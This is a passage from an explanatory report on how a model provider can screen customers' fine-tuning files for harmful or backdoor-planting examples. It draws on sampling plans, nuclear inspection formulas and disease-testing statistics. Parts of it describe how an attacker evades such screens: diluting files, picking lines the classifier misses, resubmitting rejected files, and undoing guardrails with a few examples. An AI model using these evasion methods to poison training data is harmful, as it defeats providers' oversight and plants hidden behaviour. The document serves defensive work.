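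Innocent users who behave exactly like attackers also limit how often any test can detect an attack. If a group of such users appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of other traffic, a test with a false alarm rate of at most α can detect the attackers at most α/π of the time. For example, if α is 1% and the lookalikes appear in 10% of weeks, the detection rate can't exceed 10%. A sequential test, which accumulates evidence over time, can eventually detect attackers whose requests differ even slightly from everyone else's, but waiting doesn't help if there is no difference.

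Services that resell access may come close to that case because they forward real customers' requests. Khilar cites a later Anthropic report of one such service, which sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or only about six per account per day. Khilar didn't simulate a reseller, so it isn't yet known how detectable one is from its requests alone.

Metadata helps most when a provider combines it with the content of requests. Starting from 30% of a simulated campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of them by looking for others that moved in the same direction. That test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal cut-offs, so a real search would probably find fewer.

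## How large a random sample is needed to find a few harmful items?

The sample size depends on whether the provider wants to catch files with a certain proportion of harmful lines or a certain number of them. To catch files that are at least 1% harmful, it can inspect about 300 random lines, however long the file is. To catch files with at least 50 harmful lines, it must inspect about 5.8% of the lines in every file. Both figures allow the screen to miss 5% of such files.

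Sampling is useful when a careful check, such as expert review, costs too much to run on every line. The calculations below assume that the inspector flags every harmful line and no benign ones. Real inspectors make mistakes, which changes the numbers.

### Acceptance sampling

The method, now called acceptance sampling, comes from Bell Laboratories, where Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on checking manufactured parts for the American telephone system. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they began by asking how much inspection is worth paying for. They proposed inspecting a random sample from each batch, accepting the batch if the sample held few enough defects, and otherwise inspecting the rest.

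A lot is a batch of items accepted or rejected together, here usually one training file. Under a sampling plan (n, c), the inspector draws n random items and rejects the lot if more than c are defective. Under the plan (100, 2), for example, a file passes if 100 randomly chosen lines include no more than two harmful ones.

An inspector may accept a bad lot because the sample happens to contain few of its defects. Dodge and Romig called the chance of this the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the chance that the inspector rejects a good lot because the sample happens to contain many defects. When a provider screens a customer's training file, the provider bears the consumer's risk and the customer bears the producer's risk.

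Both risks depend on which defect levels count as good and bad. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines two levels. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is the highest share of defects that the producer and consumer agree to tolerate, and a plan should nearly always accept a lot at that level. The rejectable quality level (RQL) is a higher share, at which the plan should nearly always reject the lot. The usual targets are a producer's risk of 5% at the AQL and a consumer's risk of 10% at the RQL. Lots between the two levels may be accepted or rejected.

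In a later paper, *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) showed how to choose among plans that protect the consumer equally well. In one example, a lot has 1,000 pieces and the inspector wants at most a 10% chance of accepting it if 3% are defective. The inspector can either sample 75 pieces and accept the lot only if none are defective, or sample 170 and accept it if no more than two are defective. If ordinary lots are 0.45% defective, the smaller sample sends 29% of them to full inspection and the larger one only 4%. Including those full inspections, the first plan requires inspecting an average of 340 pieces per lot and the second 205.

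So a plan that tolerates no defects needs the smallest sample but can be more expensive. It is cheaper when ordinary lots contain almost no defects, which is probably true of most customers' files if "defect" means a line that is really harmful.

### The chance of accepting a file

Suppose a file has N lines, of which D are harmful, and the provider inspects n of them with c = 0. It accepts the file only if every line it draws is benign. The first line is benign with probability (N − D)/N. If it is, N − 1 lines remain and N − D − 1 of those are benign, so the second is benign with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying all n of these fractions gives the chance of accepting the file:

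P(accept) = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

For three lines drawn from a file of ten with two harmful lines, this is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%.

When c is above zero, the provider also accepts samples with one harmful line, two harmful lines and so on up to c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance of exactly i harmful lines in the sample is:

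P(i) = C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n)

The numerator is the number of samples that combine i harmful lines with n − i benign ones, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples. The probabilities P(i) form the hypergeometric distribution. The chance of accepting the file is the sum of P(i) from i = 0 to i = c.

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots that chance against the amount of harmful material. *Attribute Sampling Plans* evaluates the plan (134, 3) for a lot of 1,000 at 1% and 5% defective. The table adds four more points from the same formula.

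| Harmful lines in a file of 1,000 | Chance that the plan (134, 3) accepts it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96.6% |
| 20 | 72.5% |
| 30 | 41.2% |
| 40 | 19.2% |
| 50 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 1.0% |

With an AQL of 1% and an RQL of 5%, the producer's risk is 3.4% and the consumer's risk is 7.8%, so the plan meets the usual targets. However, it accepts a file with 25 or 30 harmful lines about half the time. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, and inspecting every line makes it a vertical drop.

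According to NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, practitioners either look up a plan in published tables or choose two points on the operating characteristic curve and solve for the sample size n and acceptance number c that fit them. With either method, they usually state the target as a percentage.

If the sample is small compared with the file, removing a few lines hardly changes the share that is harmful, so every draw has about the same chance, p = D/N, of finding a harmful line. The acceptance formula for c = 0 then simplifies to (1 − p)^n, the binomial approximation. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the International Plant Protection Convention's standard for inspecting plant shipments, allows this approximation when the sample is less than 5% of the lot.

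The approximation (1 − p)^n errs on the safe side because it slightly overestimates the chance of missing every harmful line. Each benign line the inspector removes slightly raises the share of harmful lines among those that remain. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of safety checks on power grids, relies on the same property to keep its error guarantee valid when it samples without replacement.

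### Why a percentage plan fails against dilution

If 1% of items are harmful, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This sample size comes from solving 0.99^n = 0.05, which gives n = 298.07, and rounding up. Exact calculations for finite lots give smaller samples. IPPC lists 258 for a lot of 1,000 units, 294 for 10,000 and 298 for 100,000. Such plans are attractive because the required sample hardly grows once the lot is large.

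It also makes them fail against dilution. The table applies the plan (299, 0) to files that all contain the same 50 harmful lines.

| Lines in the file | Harmful share | Chance that the plan accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 98.5% |

The plan works as designed, since only the first file reaches 1%. But a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so the million-line file may be nearly as dangerous as the 5,000-line file.

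A clean sample is easy to misread for the same reason. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which deals with systems that pick candidates from a large pool, inverts the hypergeometric formula to set an upper limit on the number of items an audit could have missed. If 299 lines drawn at random from a file of 100,000 are all clean, the formula gives 95% confidence only that the file contains fewer than about 1,000 harmful lines.

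Plant inspectors have the same difficulty, because a 1% infestation means more infested units in a larger shipment. According to the IPPC, an authority that wants to limit how many infested units enter the country can set its tolerance as a number of units per shipment instead of a percentage, and calculate the sample size from that number.

### Setting the plan by count

A provider that does the same has to choose a tolerable count D, which is the smallest number of harmful lines the screen is designed to catch. It then needs a sample large enough to keep the miss rate, the chance of accepting a file with D harmful lines, below some limit β.

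The easiest way to derive the sample size is to look at the draw from the harmful lines' side. If the provider marks n of the N lines for inspection at random, any particular harmful line stays unmarked with probability 1 − n/N. When D is small compared with the file, the D harmful lines escape almost independently, so all of them escape with probability:

miss rate ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

Dodge and Romig already had the approximation above in 1929. In their appendix, they swapped the roles of the sample and the defective items in the binomial formula and found the result more accurate. Their version covers any c and reduces to the approximation above when c is zero.

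Setting the miss rate equal to β and solving for n gives:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The expression in brackets doesn't contain N, so once the provider has chosen D and β, it has to inspect the same fraction of every file. If benign lines double the size of the file, the sample also doubles and the miss rate stays the same.

| Tolerable count (D) | Fraction to inspect, 5% miss rate | Fraction to inspect, 1% miss rate | Lines to inspect in a file of 100,000, 5% miss rate |
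|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 25,887 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% | 5,816 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1,192 |

For a 5% miss rate, the fraction of the file that the provider has to read is roughly 3/D, where D is the number of harmful lines, unless D is very small. If there is only one harmful line, the provider has to read 95% of the file, because the line is equally likely to be anywhere.

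This protection takes a lot of review time for large files. At 30 seconds a line, a reviewer would need two and a half hours for 299 lines and about 48 hours for 5,816. But the review time per submitted line is constant, so a provider that charges for training by the amount of data could include inspection in the price. A customer who padded a file would then pay for the extra checking.

IPPC criticises sampling a fixed proportion, such as 2% of every shipment, because the confidence of detecting a given percentage of infestation then changes with the size of the shipment. This is correct when the tolerance is stated as a percentage, but a fixed proportion keeps the confidence constant when the tolerance is stated as a number of infested items.

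The two kinds of plan give nearly the same sample size when D is 1% of the file. For example, with D = 50 in a file of 5,000 lines, the count-based plan requires inspecting 291 lines and the percentage plan 299. With the same D in a file of 1,000 lines, the count-based plan requires 59. A provider that also worries about emergent misalignment, which seems to depend more on the share of harmful examples than on their number, could calculate both sample sizes and use the larger.

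A plan with c = 0 also rejects some files with fewer than D harmful lines. If the provider inspects 5.8% of a file with five harmful lines, it finds at least one, and so rejects the file, about 26% of the time. To let more of these files pass, the provider can allow one harmful line in the sample (c = 1) and inspect 9.1% of the file. It still misses a file with 50 harmful lines 5% of the time, but it rejects a file with five only about 7% of the time.

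### The formula in nuclear inspections

The formula n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D)) is standard in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether a country has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary gives it as the basic sample-size formula (IAEA, 2022). The agency's inspectors face a problem similar to a provider's, because the amount of material needed to build a weapon doesn't depend on the size of the stock it is stolen from.

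The inspectors calculate D by dividing the amount they want to detect by the average amount in each item. An older manual, IAEA (1982), gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. To divert 1,500 kg, someone would have to empty 75 items, so D is 75. For a 5% miss rate, the formula gives 469.87, so the inspectors check 470 items, or about 3.9% of the total.

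They don't always aim that high. The glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common targets for the chance of detection. At the same plant, a 50% chance would require sampling 111 items and a 90% chance 363. A modest chance of detection may be enough when being caught has severe consequences, but that reasoning applies less to a customer who can open another account.

The manual also considers a diversion spread over several parts of the plant. It divides the plant's material into seven groups, calculates a sample for each, and tries three ways of splitting the 1,500 kg among them. The chance of missing every emptied item is between 4.3% and 4.9% in all three cases, although it is much higher in any single group.

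The same calculation applies when a customer splits harmful lines among several files. Suppose one file has 30 of them and another has 20, and the provider inspects 5.8% of each. The inspection misses every harmful line in the first file with probability 0.942^30 and every one in the second with probability 0.942^20. It misses all 50 with probability 0.942^50, or 5%, the same as if they were in one file. But the two cases are equivalent only if the provider rejects both files when it finds a harmful line in either, so that the rule covers everything the model is trained on.

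Safeguards inspectors also simplify by assuming that every item holds the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary. A diverter who takes the fullest containers needs fewer of them, so no single D is correct. Harmful examples also vary in strength, as Paulo and colleagues found, and probably by more. Someone who selected the strongest examples could stay below a D that the provider based on average ones.

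### Checking the formula against the exact calculation

The formula is an approximation, so each cell of the table gives the formula's sample size, rounded up, followed by the exact minimum from the hypergeometric distribution. Both are for a 5% miss rate.

| Tolerable count (D) | File of 1,000 | File of 10,000 | File of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 / 950 | 9,500 / 9,500 | 95,000 / 95,000 |
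| 10 | 259 / 258 | 2,589 / 2,588 | 25,887 / 25,886 |
| 50 | 59 / 57 | 582 / 581 | 5,816 / 5,815 |
| 250 | 12 / 11 | 120 / 118 | 1,192 / 1,190 |

The formula never gives too small a sample here, and its sample is at most two lines larger than necessary. Krieger and Burr report a similar result for nuclear inspections in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample was at most three items smaller than the approximate one.

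The approximation estimates a sample's miss rate less accurately when harmful lines make up much of the file. With 250 harmful lines in 1,000 and a sample of 12, it gives a miss rate of 4.9%, but the true rate is 3.1%. The 1982 manual corrects for this by replacing N in the formula with N − (D − 1)/2. It also notes that a sample never needs more than N − D + 1 items, because a sample of that size must include at least one of the D defects.

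### What random selection secures

If every possible set of n lines is equally likely to be the sample, the chance of missing all the harmful lines is the same whether they are at the beginning or end of the file, grouped or scattered, so none of the formulas include their position. A customer who knows the sample size, the formula and the reviewer's habits still can't make the harmful lines harder to find by choosing where to put them, and can lower the chance of detection only by using fewer of them.

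The 1982 manual tested this idea by treating the inspection as a game in which the diverter chooses the best place to steal from and the inspector chooses sample sizes to limit the damage. The best sample size for the uranium items was 479, close to the 470 from the simple formula.

For this to work, the customer must commit to the file before the provider draws the sample. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built this order into a system that checks whether a company that trains models for others has done the agreed training. The company first seals its record of every training step with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone edits the record. The auditor then chooses which steps to repeat. In the full design, the choice depends on a public random number released after the sealing, so the company cannot predict which steps will be chosen.

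If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the exact formula gives a 5% chance of catching at least one false step when there is one, 23% when there are five and 41% when there are ten. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes another system for auditing training, uses the approximate form, in which sampling a fraction π of the record detects at least one of k altered blocks with probability 1 − (1 − π)^k. It recommends looking for poisoned data by sampling only the part of the record that holds the training inputs, since checking other parts can't find it.

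A provider that screens customers' files can follow the same order. It stores the uploaded file, picks lines to check with a random generator that the customer can't predict, and then trains on the stored copy. If the customer could replace the file after the check, or guess beforehand which lines would be checked, the stated miss rate would no longer hold.

The provider also has to treat a rejection as final. With a 5% miss rate, a customer who resubmitted the same bad file 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting it through at least once if the provider drew a new random sample each time. IPPC forbids repeating a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. Dodge and Romig's procedure avoids the problem by inspecting every item in a lot that fails, and a provider could likewise inspect every example in any file that resembles one it has already rejected.

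Deleting the harmful lines found in the sample and then accepting the file would be a worse mistake. In a file with 50 harmful lines, a 5.8% sample contains about three on average, so deleting those would leave about 47 in the file.

The share of accepted files that are bad depends on how many submitted files are bad, as well as on the miss rate. If one submitted file in ten contained 50 harmful lines, a 5% miss rate would leave about 0.6% of accepted files bad. If half of submitted files did, the share would be 4.8%. Dodge and Romig considered promising the consumer a limit on this share, but decided against it because the share depends on how often the producer submits bad lots. Their reason applies even more strongly when some people submitting files are trying to deceive the provider.

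### How a sample stops being random

The simplest mistake is to inspect only the start of the file. If a reviewer reads the first 582 lines of 10,000 and all 50 harmful lines come later, the reviewer will miss every one, whereas a random sample of 582 lines would miss them all about 5% of the time. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a company adds an abusive chat log to the end of a clean dataset. IPPC uses the term "convenience sampling" for taking whatever is easiest to reach, and warns that it supports no statistical conclusion about the rest of the lot. The same is true when a reviewer scrolls through the file and picks lines that feel random.

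Inspecting every 20th line can also fail if the harmful lines are evenly spaced. Suppose a file of 1,000 lines has a harmful line in every 20th position, perhaps because a script assembled it from 20 sources in rotation. If the reviewer starts at a random position among the first 20 and then takes every 20th line, the sample contains either all 50 harmful lines or none of them, and it has a 95% chance of containing none. A sample of 50 lines drawn individually at random would have about a 7% chance of containing none.

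Reading in blocks has a similar effect. A reviewer may find six random blocks of 100 consecutive lines easier to read than 600 separate lines, but the blocks amount to only six independent draws from the file. If a file of 10,000 lines has 50 harmful lines, all in one of its 100 blocks, a reviewer who reads six blocks misses all of them 94% of the time, compared with 4.5% for 600 separate lines.

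Clustering does not change the chance of finding a harmful line when the provider draws lines at random one at a time, because the hypergeometric formula holds for any arrangement. IPPC's statement that clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation is therefore too strong for such a file, though it is a fair warning for plant inspectors, who often have to open whole boxes. The inspectors' usual remedy also works for files. The provider divides the file into sections and draws the same fraction at random from each, so the sample includes lines from every section and the miss rate stays at or below (1 − n/N)^D.

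Duplicates cause trouble when the provider samples from a different list than the one the model trains on. Suppose a file contains 50 copies of one harmful line, and the provider removes duplicates to save reviewers' time but trains on the original file. The reviewers' list now contains that line only once, so a 5.8% sample has a 5.8% chance of including it, although the provider believes it has a 95% chance of catching 50 harmful lines. Near-copies create the same problem if the provider groups similar lines and checks one from each group. The provider should either sample the full file or train on the reduced one.

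The unit of sampling matters for a similar reason. One line of a training file can hold a long conversation with many harmful answers, so a file with ten harmful lines could contain hundreds of harmful examples. The provider can split such lines into separate exchanges before drawing the sample. Training settings can also multiply the effect, since a customer who runs five passes over the file shows the model each harmful line five times. The screen may therefore need to detect smaller numbers of harmful lines in jobs with many passes.

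A provider could also inspect only the lines that look suspicious instead of sampling at random, but this would miss harmful lines that look normal. Xia and colleagues tested a partial version, which sent part of the sample to training steps with unusual statistics. The method flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. For the altered learning rates, it cut median audit time by 49% to 67% compared with purely random sampling. When it flagged none of the skipped updates, reaching the same chance of detection took 38% longer.

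Their design reserves part of the sample for a random draw from all the remaining steps, although rounding can reduce that part to zero when the sample is very small. Only the random part can catch violations that look normal. A provider that inspects suspicious lines first should therefore calculate its miss rate from the random part alone, unless it has measured how often harmful lines look suspicious.

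## What happens when the classifier itself makes mistakes?

In a large file, the classifier's false alarms can outnumber the harmful lines so heavily that the share of flagged lines is nearly useless for judging the file. A provider can solve this by having someone check every flagged line. Misses are harder to deal with, because the provider never sees them and they often come in groups.

### The apparent share

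A classifier's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a line that is in fact harmful. Its false positive rate is the probability that it flags a benign line. If a share p of the file is harmful, s is the sensitivity and a is the false positive rate, the classifier will on average flag this share of the file:

apparent share = p × s + (1 − p) × a

The apparent share of harmful lines is the share the classifier flags, which includes harmful lines it catches and benign lines it flags by mistake. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) explain in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* that statisticians usually put this apparent share into the binomial sampling formula in place of the true one.

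The table does this for the plan (134, 3), which accepts a file if the classifier flags at most three of 134 random lines. The file is very large, and the imperfect classifier has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

| Harmful share of the file | Chance of acceptance, perfect classifier | Chance of acceptance, imperfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 1% | 95.4% | 78.0% |
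| 2% | 71.9% | 54.5% |
| 3% | 42.7% | 33.5% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| 7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Classifier errors flatten the operating characteristic curve, so the plan rejects more good files and accepts more of the very bad ones. The curves with and without errors cross where 4.8% of the file is harmful, because at that point the number of harmless lines the classifier flags equals the number of harmful lines it misses.

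Yang and Chang (2014) derived this crossing point in *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector*. It equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss probability (here 1% / 21%). Their work began at a Korean maker of screen backlights, where managers suspected that buyers' inspectors always overstated the number of defects. In the company's own trial, an inspector wrongly rejected 0.86% of good items and missed 4.5% of bad ones. By their formula, that inspector would overstate any defect share below 16%.

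Most training files are probably far below 4.8% harmful, so the flagged share will usually be too high. If 50 lines in 100,000 are harmful, the true share is 0.05% and the flagged share is 1.04%, about 21 times as high.

### Cameron and Baldock's model

Vets have the same difficulty when they survey herds for disease. They check a sample of animals with a test that can give both false positives and false negatives, then have to decide whether the herd is infected. Cameron and Baldock published a widely used formula for this in 1998. Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade”*, applies it to shipments of salamanders, which can carry a lethal fungus.

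For a training file of N lines with D harmful ones, the formula gives the probability that a sample of n lines produces exactly x flags:

1. The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance that the sample contains y harmful lines.
2. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the classifier flags j of those y lines.
3. A second binomial distribution gives the chance that it also flags x − j of the n − y benign lines.
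4. Multiplying the three and adding up the results for every possible y and j gives the answer.

In symbols, where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a:

P(x) = Σ_y [C(D, y) × C(N − D, n − y) / C(N, n)] × Σ_j [C(y, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(y − j) × C(n − y, x − j) × a^(x − j) × (1 − a)^(n − y − x + j)]

Brunner considers a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected, and a skin swab that detects 80% of infections and gives no false positives. An inspector would have to test 79 animals for a 95% chance of at least one positive result, compared with 63 if the test were perfect.

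Misses also limit how much testing more animals helps. Swabbing all 100 would still miss all three infections 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). If only one animal were infected, the inspector would miss it at least 20% of the time. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that proving a population is uninfected requires a perfect test on every individual. A provider therefore can't prove that its data contains no harmful examples, even by scanning every line, because it has no perfect test.

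If the classifier produces false positives, the screen's designer also has to decide how many positive results to tolerate. Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* describes a program that chooses this number, called the cut-point, together with the sample size. The program starts with a cut-point of zero and finds the smallest sample that would detect an infected herd often enough. It then checks how often a healthy herd would pass. If that is too rare, it raises the cut-point by one and looks for a larger sample.

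For a herd of 50 with five infected animals and a test that is right 98% of the time for both infected and uninfected animals, the program recommends testing 39 animals and allowing up to two positives. If no more than two test positive, a vet can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the herd are infected. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, says the method allows this kind of statement.

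Cut-points work well when a survey is designed to detect a high proportion of cases. For a population of 10,000 with 10% infected and a test that is right 95% of the time, Green's program gives a sample size of only 109 animals and allows up to nine positives. But the program stops with an error message if even testing the whole population would not be enough, which can easily happen with a training file that has a low proportion of harmful examples.

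There are simpler formulas for tests without false positives. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives one that extends the approximation for error-free sampling. If the provider inspects a fraction f of the file, it catches a given harmful line only if it both draws the line and flags it, which has probability f × s. The chance of missing all D harmful lines is therefore:

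miss rate ≈ (1 − f × s)^D

The required sample size is the size a perfect classifier would need, divided by the actual classifier's sensitivity (the share of harmful examples it recognizes). If 50 of 100,000 lines are harmful, a perfect classifier needs a sample of 5,816 lines for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity needs 7,270.

Plant inspectors use a slightly different shortcut. The IPPC defines the efficacy of detection as the probability that inspecting an infested unit reveals the pest, and advises against assuming it is 100%. Its method multiplies the number of infested units by the efficacy, then assumes that inspecting any of the remaining units would reveal the pest. At 80% efficacy, 50 harmful lines are counted as 40 detectable ones, which gives a sample of 7,216 lines. Sergeant's formula requires slightly more, but the difference hardly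 matters.

Both shortcuts leave out false positives on the assumption that someone will rule them out. In *FFD*, a guide to software for planning disease surveys, Kopacka explains that a positive result can have consequences so serious that vets can be expected to recheck it thoroughly with several tests. A provider that only counts flags skips this rechecking.

### Fifty harmful examples among 100,000

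Suppose a file has 100,000 examples, of which 50 are harmful, and the provider scans all of them. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent. On average, it flags 40 of the harmful examples and about 1,000 of the benign ones.

The number of false flags varies by chance. Its standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31.5, so most clean files of this size get between 940 and 1,060 flags. The file with 50 harmful examples gets about 1,040, which is within that range.

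The table shows what happens if the provider rejects files that exceed a fixed number of flags.

| Most flags accepted | Clean files rejected | Files with 50 harmful examples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 987 | 65% | 5% |
| 1,020 | 26% | 27% |
| 1,052 | 5% | 66% |
| 2,000 | Practically none | Practically all |

No limit on the number of flags cleanly separates harmful files from clean ones. A limit strict enough to catch the harmful file 95% of the time would also reject about two-thirds of clean files. With a limit of 2,000 flags, or 2% of the file, the provider would usually accept a file unless it had more than about 1,270 harmful examples.

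Dilution causes this problem too. The number of true flags stays at 40 as the file grows, but the random variation in false flags grows with the square root of the file's size. In a file of 1,000 lines, the true flags would raise the total by about 13 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The rise is four standard deviations in 10,000 lines, 1.3 in 100,000 and 0.4 in a million. A provider would still have this problem if it subtracted the expected number of false flags before applying its limit.

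The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the provider knows the false positive rate exactly. If the rate for one customer's data were 1.04% instead of 1%, a clean file would get 40 extra flags, the same number that the 50 harmful examples produce. Real differences between customers are probably much larger. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's moderation models may be biased in how they treat text about certain demographic groups, so a harmless file about one of those groups could get more flags than usual. A provider would need to test about 250,000 benign lines of the same kind to estimate the rate to within 0.04 percentage points. Green also found that the required sample size depends much more on uncertainty about false positives than on uncertainty about sensitivity.

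Correcting the total mathematically doesn't help either. Sergeant gives a formula that estimates the true share from the apparent one:

true share ≈ (apparent share − a) / (s − a)

For 1,040 flags, the estimate is about 51 harmful examples. That is close to the true number, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −29 to 130. A file with no harmful examples that happened to get 980 flags would have an estimate of −25.

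Checking each flagged line solves the problem. A reviewer who reads all 1,040 flagged lines will find about 40 harmful ones, or none if the file is clean. At 30 seconds a line, this takes a little under nine hours, compared with about 48 hours for a random sample of 5,816 lines. If the reviewer reads the flagged lines in random order, they will reach the first harmful one after about 25 lines on average, so the provider can reject a bad file within minutes. Clean files take the most work because the reviewer has to read every flagged line.

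Reviewers make mistakes too. When a line counts as harmful only if two successive checks both flag it, Sergeant multiplies the sensitivities of the checks. A reviewer who recognises 90% of harmful lines would reduce the overall sensitivity from 80% to 72%. This drop hardly matters if one confirmed line is enough to reject the file. It could matter more if reviewers become careless, which seems likely when about 96% of the lines they read are harmless.

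### Rejecting a file and cleaning it

A provider that finds harmful lines in a file can reject the whole file, or delete those lines and train on the rest. The classifier's misses matter only if the provider deletes lines, because the harmful lines it missed stay in the training data. Rejecting the file discards them too.

In the example, deleting every flagged line removes 40 harmful examples and leaves about ten, although by chance the number left could be anywhere from about five to 16. The share of harmful examples falls to 0.01%, but even ten may matter. Qi and colleagues overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails with ten examples, though their file contained nothing else.

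The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments gives a rough estimate of how much cleaning reduces a backdoor's success rate. In a file of 100,000 examples, it predicts a success rate of about 85% with 50 poisoned examples and 7% with ten. A classifier that cut the number from 50 to ten would therefore help a lot, but that result depends on the attacker having used only 50. If the attacker had used 200, the same classifier would leave about 40, and the predicted success rate would be 84%.

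Cleaning therefore removes a fixed proportion of the harmful lines, so an attacker can compensate by adding more. If the provider instead rejects the whole file, adding lines makes detection more likely, because each one gives the provider another chance to find one. A customer who wants 50 harmful lines to survive cleaning at 80% sensitivity has to submit about 250, and a provider that rejects files on the first confirmed harmful line would almost certainly catch that file.

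Scanning a cleaned file again with the same classifier is no use, because a classifier normally gives the same line the same score. Any harmful lines that remain are ones it has already missed, so the file will pass, which could give the provider false confidence.

Cleaning makes more sense when the harm depends on the share of harmful examples, as emergent misalignment seems to, or when a customer has included a few bad lines by accident. Even then, the provider should delete only the lines a reviewer has confirmed as harmful. Deleting every flagged line would also remove about 1,000 benign ones, possibly including examples of the model responding well to difficult requests.

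### When misses are not independent

If the provider scans the whole file, f is 1 and the miss rate formula becomes (1 − s)^D. For 50 harmful lines and 80% sensitivity, this is 0.2^50, or about one in 10^35. That number is unrealistically low because it assumes that the classifier has an independent 80% chance of catching each line. In practice, a classifier that misses one line tends to miss others like it.

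The table shows the chance of missing all 50 harmful lines in a complete scan under different assumptions.

| The 50 harmful lines | Chance that the classifier misses all of them |
|---|---|
| Unrelated lines, each with an 80% chance of a flag | About 1 in 10^35 |
| Ten groups of five near-copies, each group caught or missed together | About 1 in 10 million |
| Fifty copies of one line | 20% |
| Lines that the classifier flags only 5% of the time | 8% |
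| Lines that it flags only 1% of the time | 61% |
| Lines of a kind that it never flags | 100% |

The formula can use the classifier's average sensitivity when sensitivity varies between lines in the same file. Suppose the classifier always catches 40 of the 50 lines and never catches the other ten. The average sensitivity is 80%, and a random sample is slightly more likely to catch something than the formula predicts. Sergeant uses the average in this way when sensitivity varies between animals.

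A classifier's sensitivity on one file can be very different from its average on the test set. Suppose it catches every harmful line in 80% of harmful files and none in the rest, perhaps because those files are in a language it handles badly. Its average sensitivity is 80%, but it completely misses a fifth of harmful files, however many harmful lines they contain.

An adversary can cause this on purpose by choosing harmful lines that the classifier tends to miss. The 80% sensitivity then applies only to other people's harmful lines. If the real sensitivity for this file is 5%, the sample of 7,270 lines will miss the file 83% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Random sampling protects against a customer who chooses where to put harmful lines, but not against one who chooses lines that the inspector can't recognise. The poisoned number lists that taught Qwen to answer in German are an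 extreme case of such lines.

Using several classifiers can help if they make different mistakes. In an example from Maisano and colleagues, five inspectors judge the same three garments from each lot of 15. When a garment counted as defective only if most inspectors rejected it, the operating characteristic curve stayed close to the error-free one, even though the less experienced inspectors missed more than 40% of defects. When one inspector's rejection was enough, the plan rejected far too many good lots.

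Three independent classifiers like the one in the example would have these combined error rates:

| Rule for flagging a line | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 80% | 1% |
| At least two of three flag it | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| Any of three flags it | 99.2% | 3.0% |

The majority rule looks better on both measures than a single classifier. The any-flag rule catches more but gives a reviewer about 3,000 false flags to read in a file of 100,000 lines. Maisano and colleagues warn that their results no longer hold if inspectors tend to misjudge the same type of flaw. This is a serious limitation for language models, since many moderation models are trained on similar data and probably share some blind spots. In the worst case, all three classifiers miss the same lines, and combining them catches no more than using one.

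### What published accuracy figures mean

OpenAI's information sheet is dated June 2, 2026, but it describes a model from September 2024 and tests that the company ran then. The model isn't obsolete, though. It is the only version listed on the model page OpenAI's *omni-moderation-latest*. The sheet gives these figures for text:

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
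| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Advice on illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Illicit acts involving violence or weapons | 0.725 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Lowering the classifier's cut-off score for flagging an item usually raises recall and lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and a perfect classifier has an area of 1.

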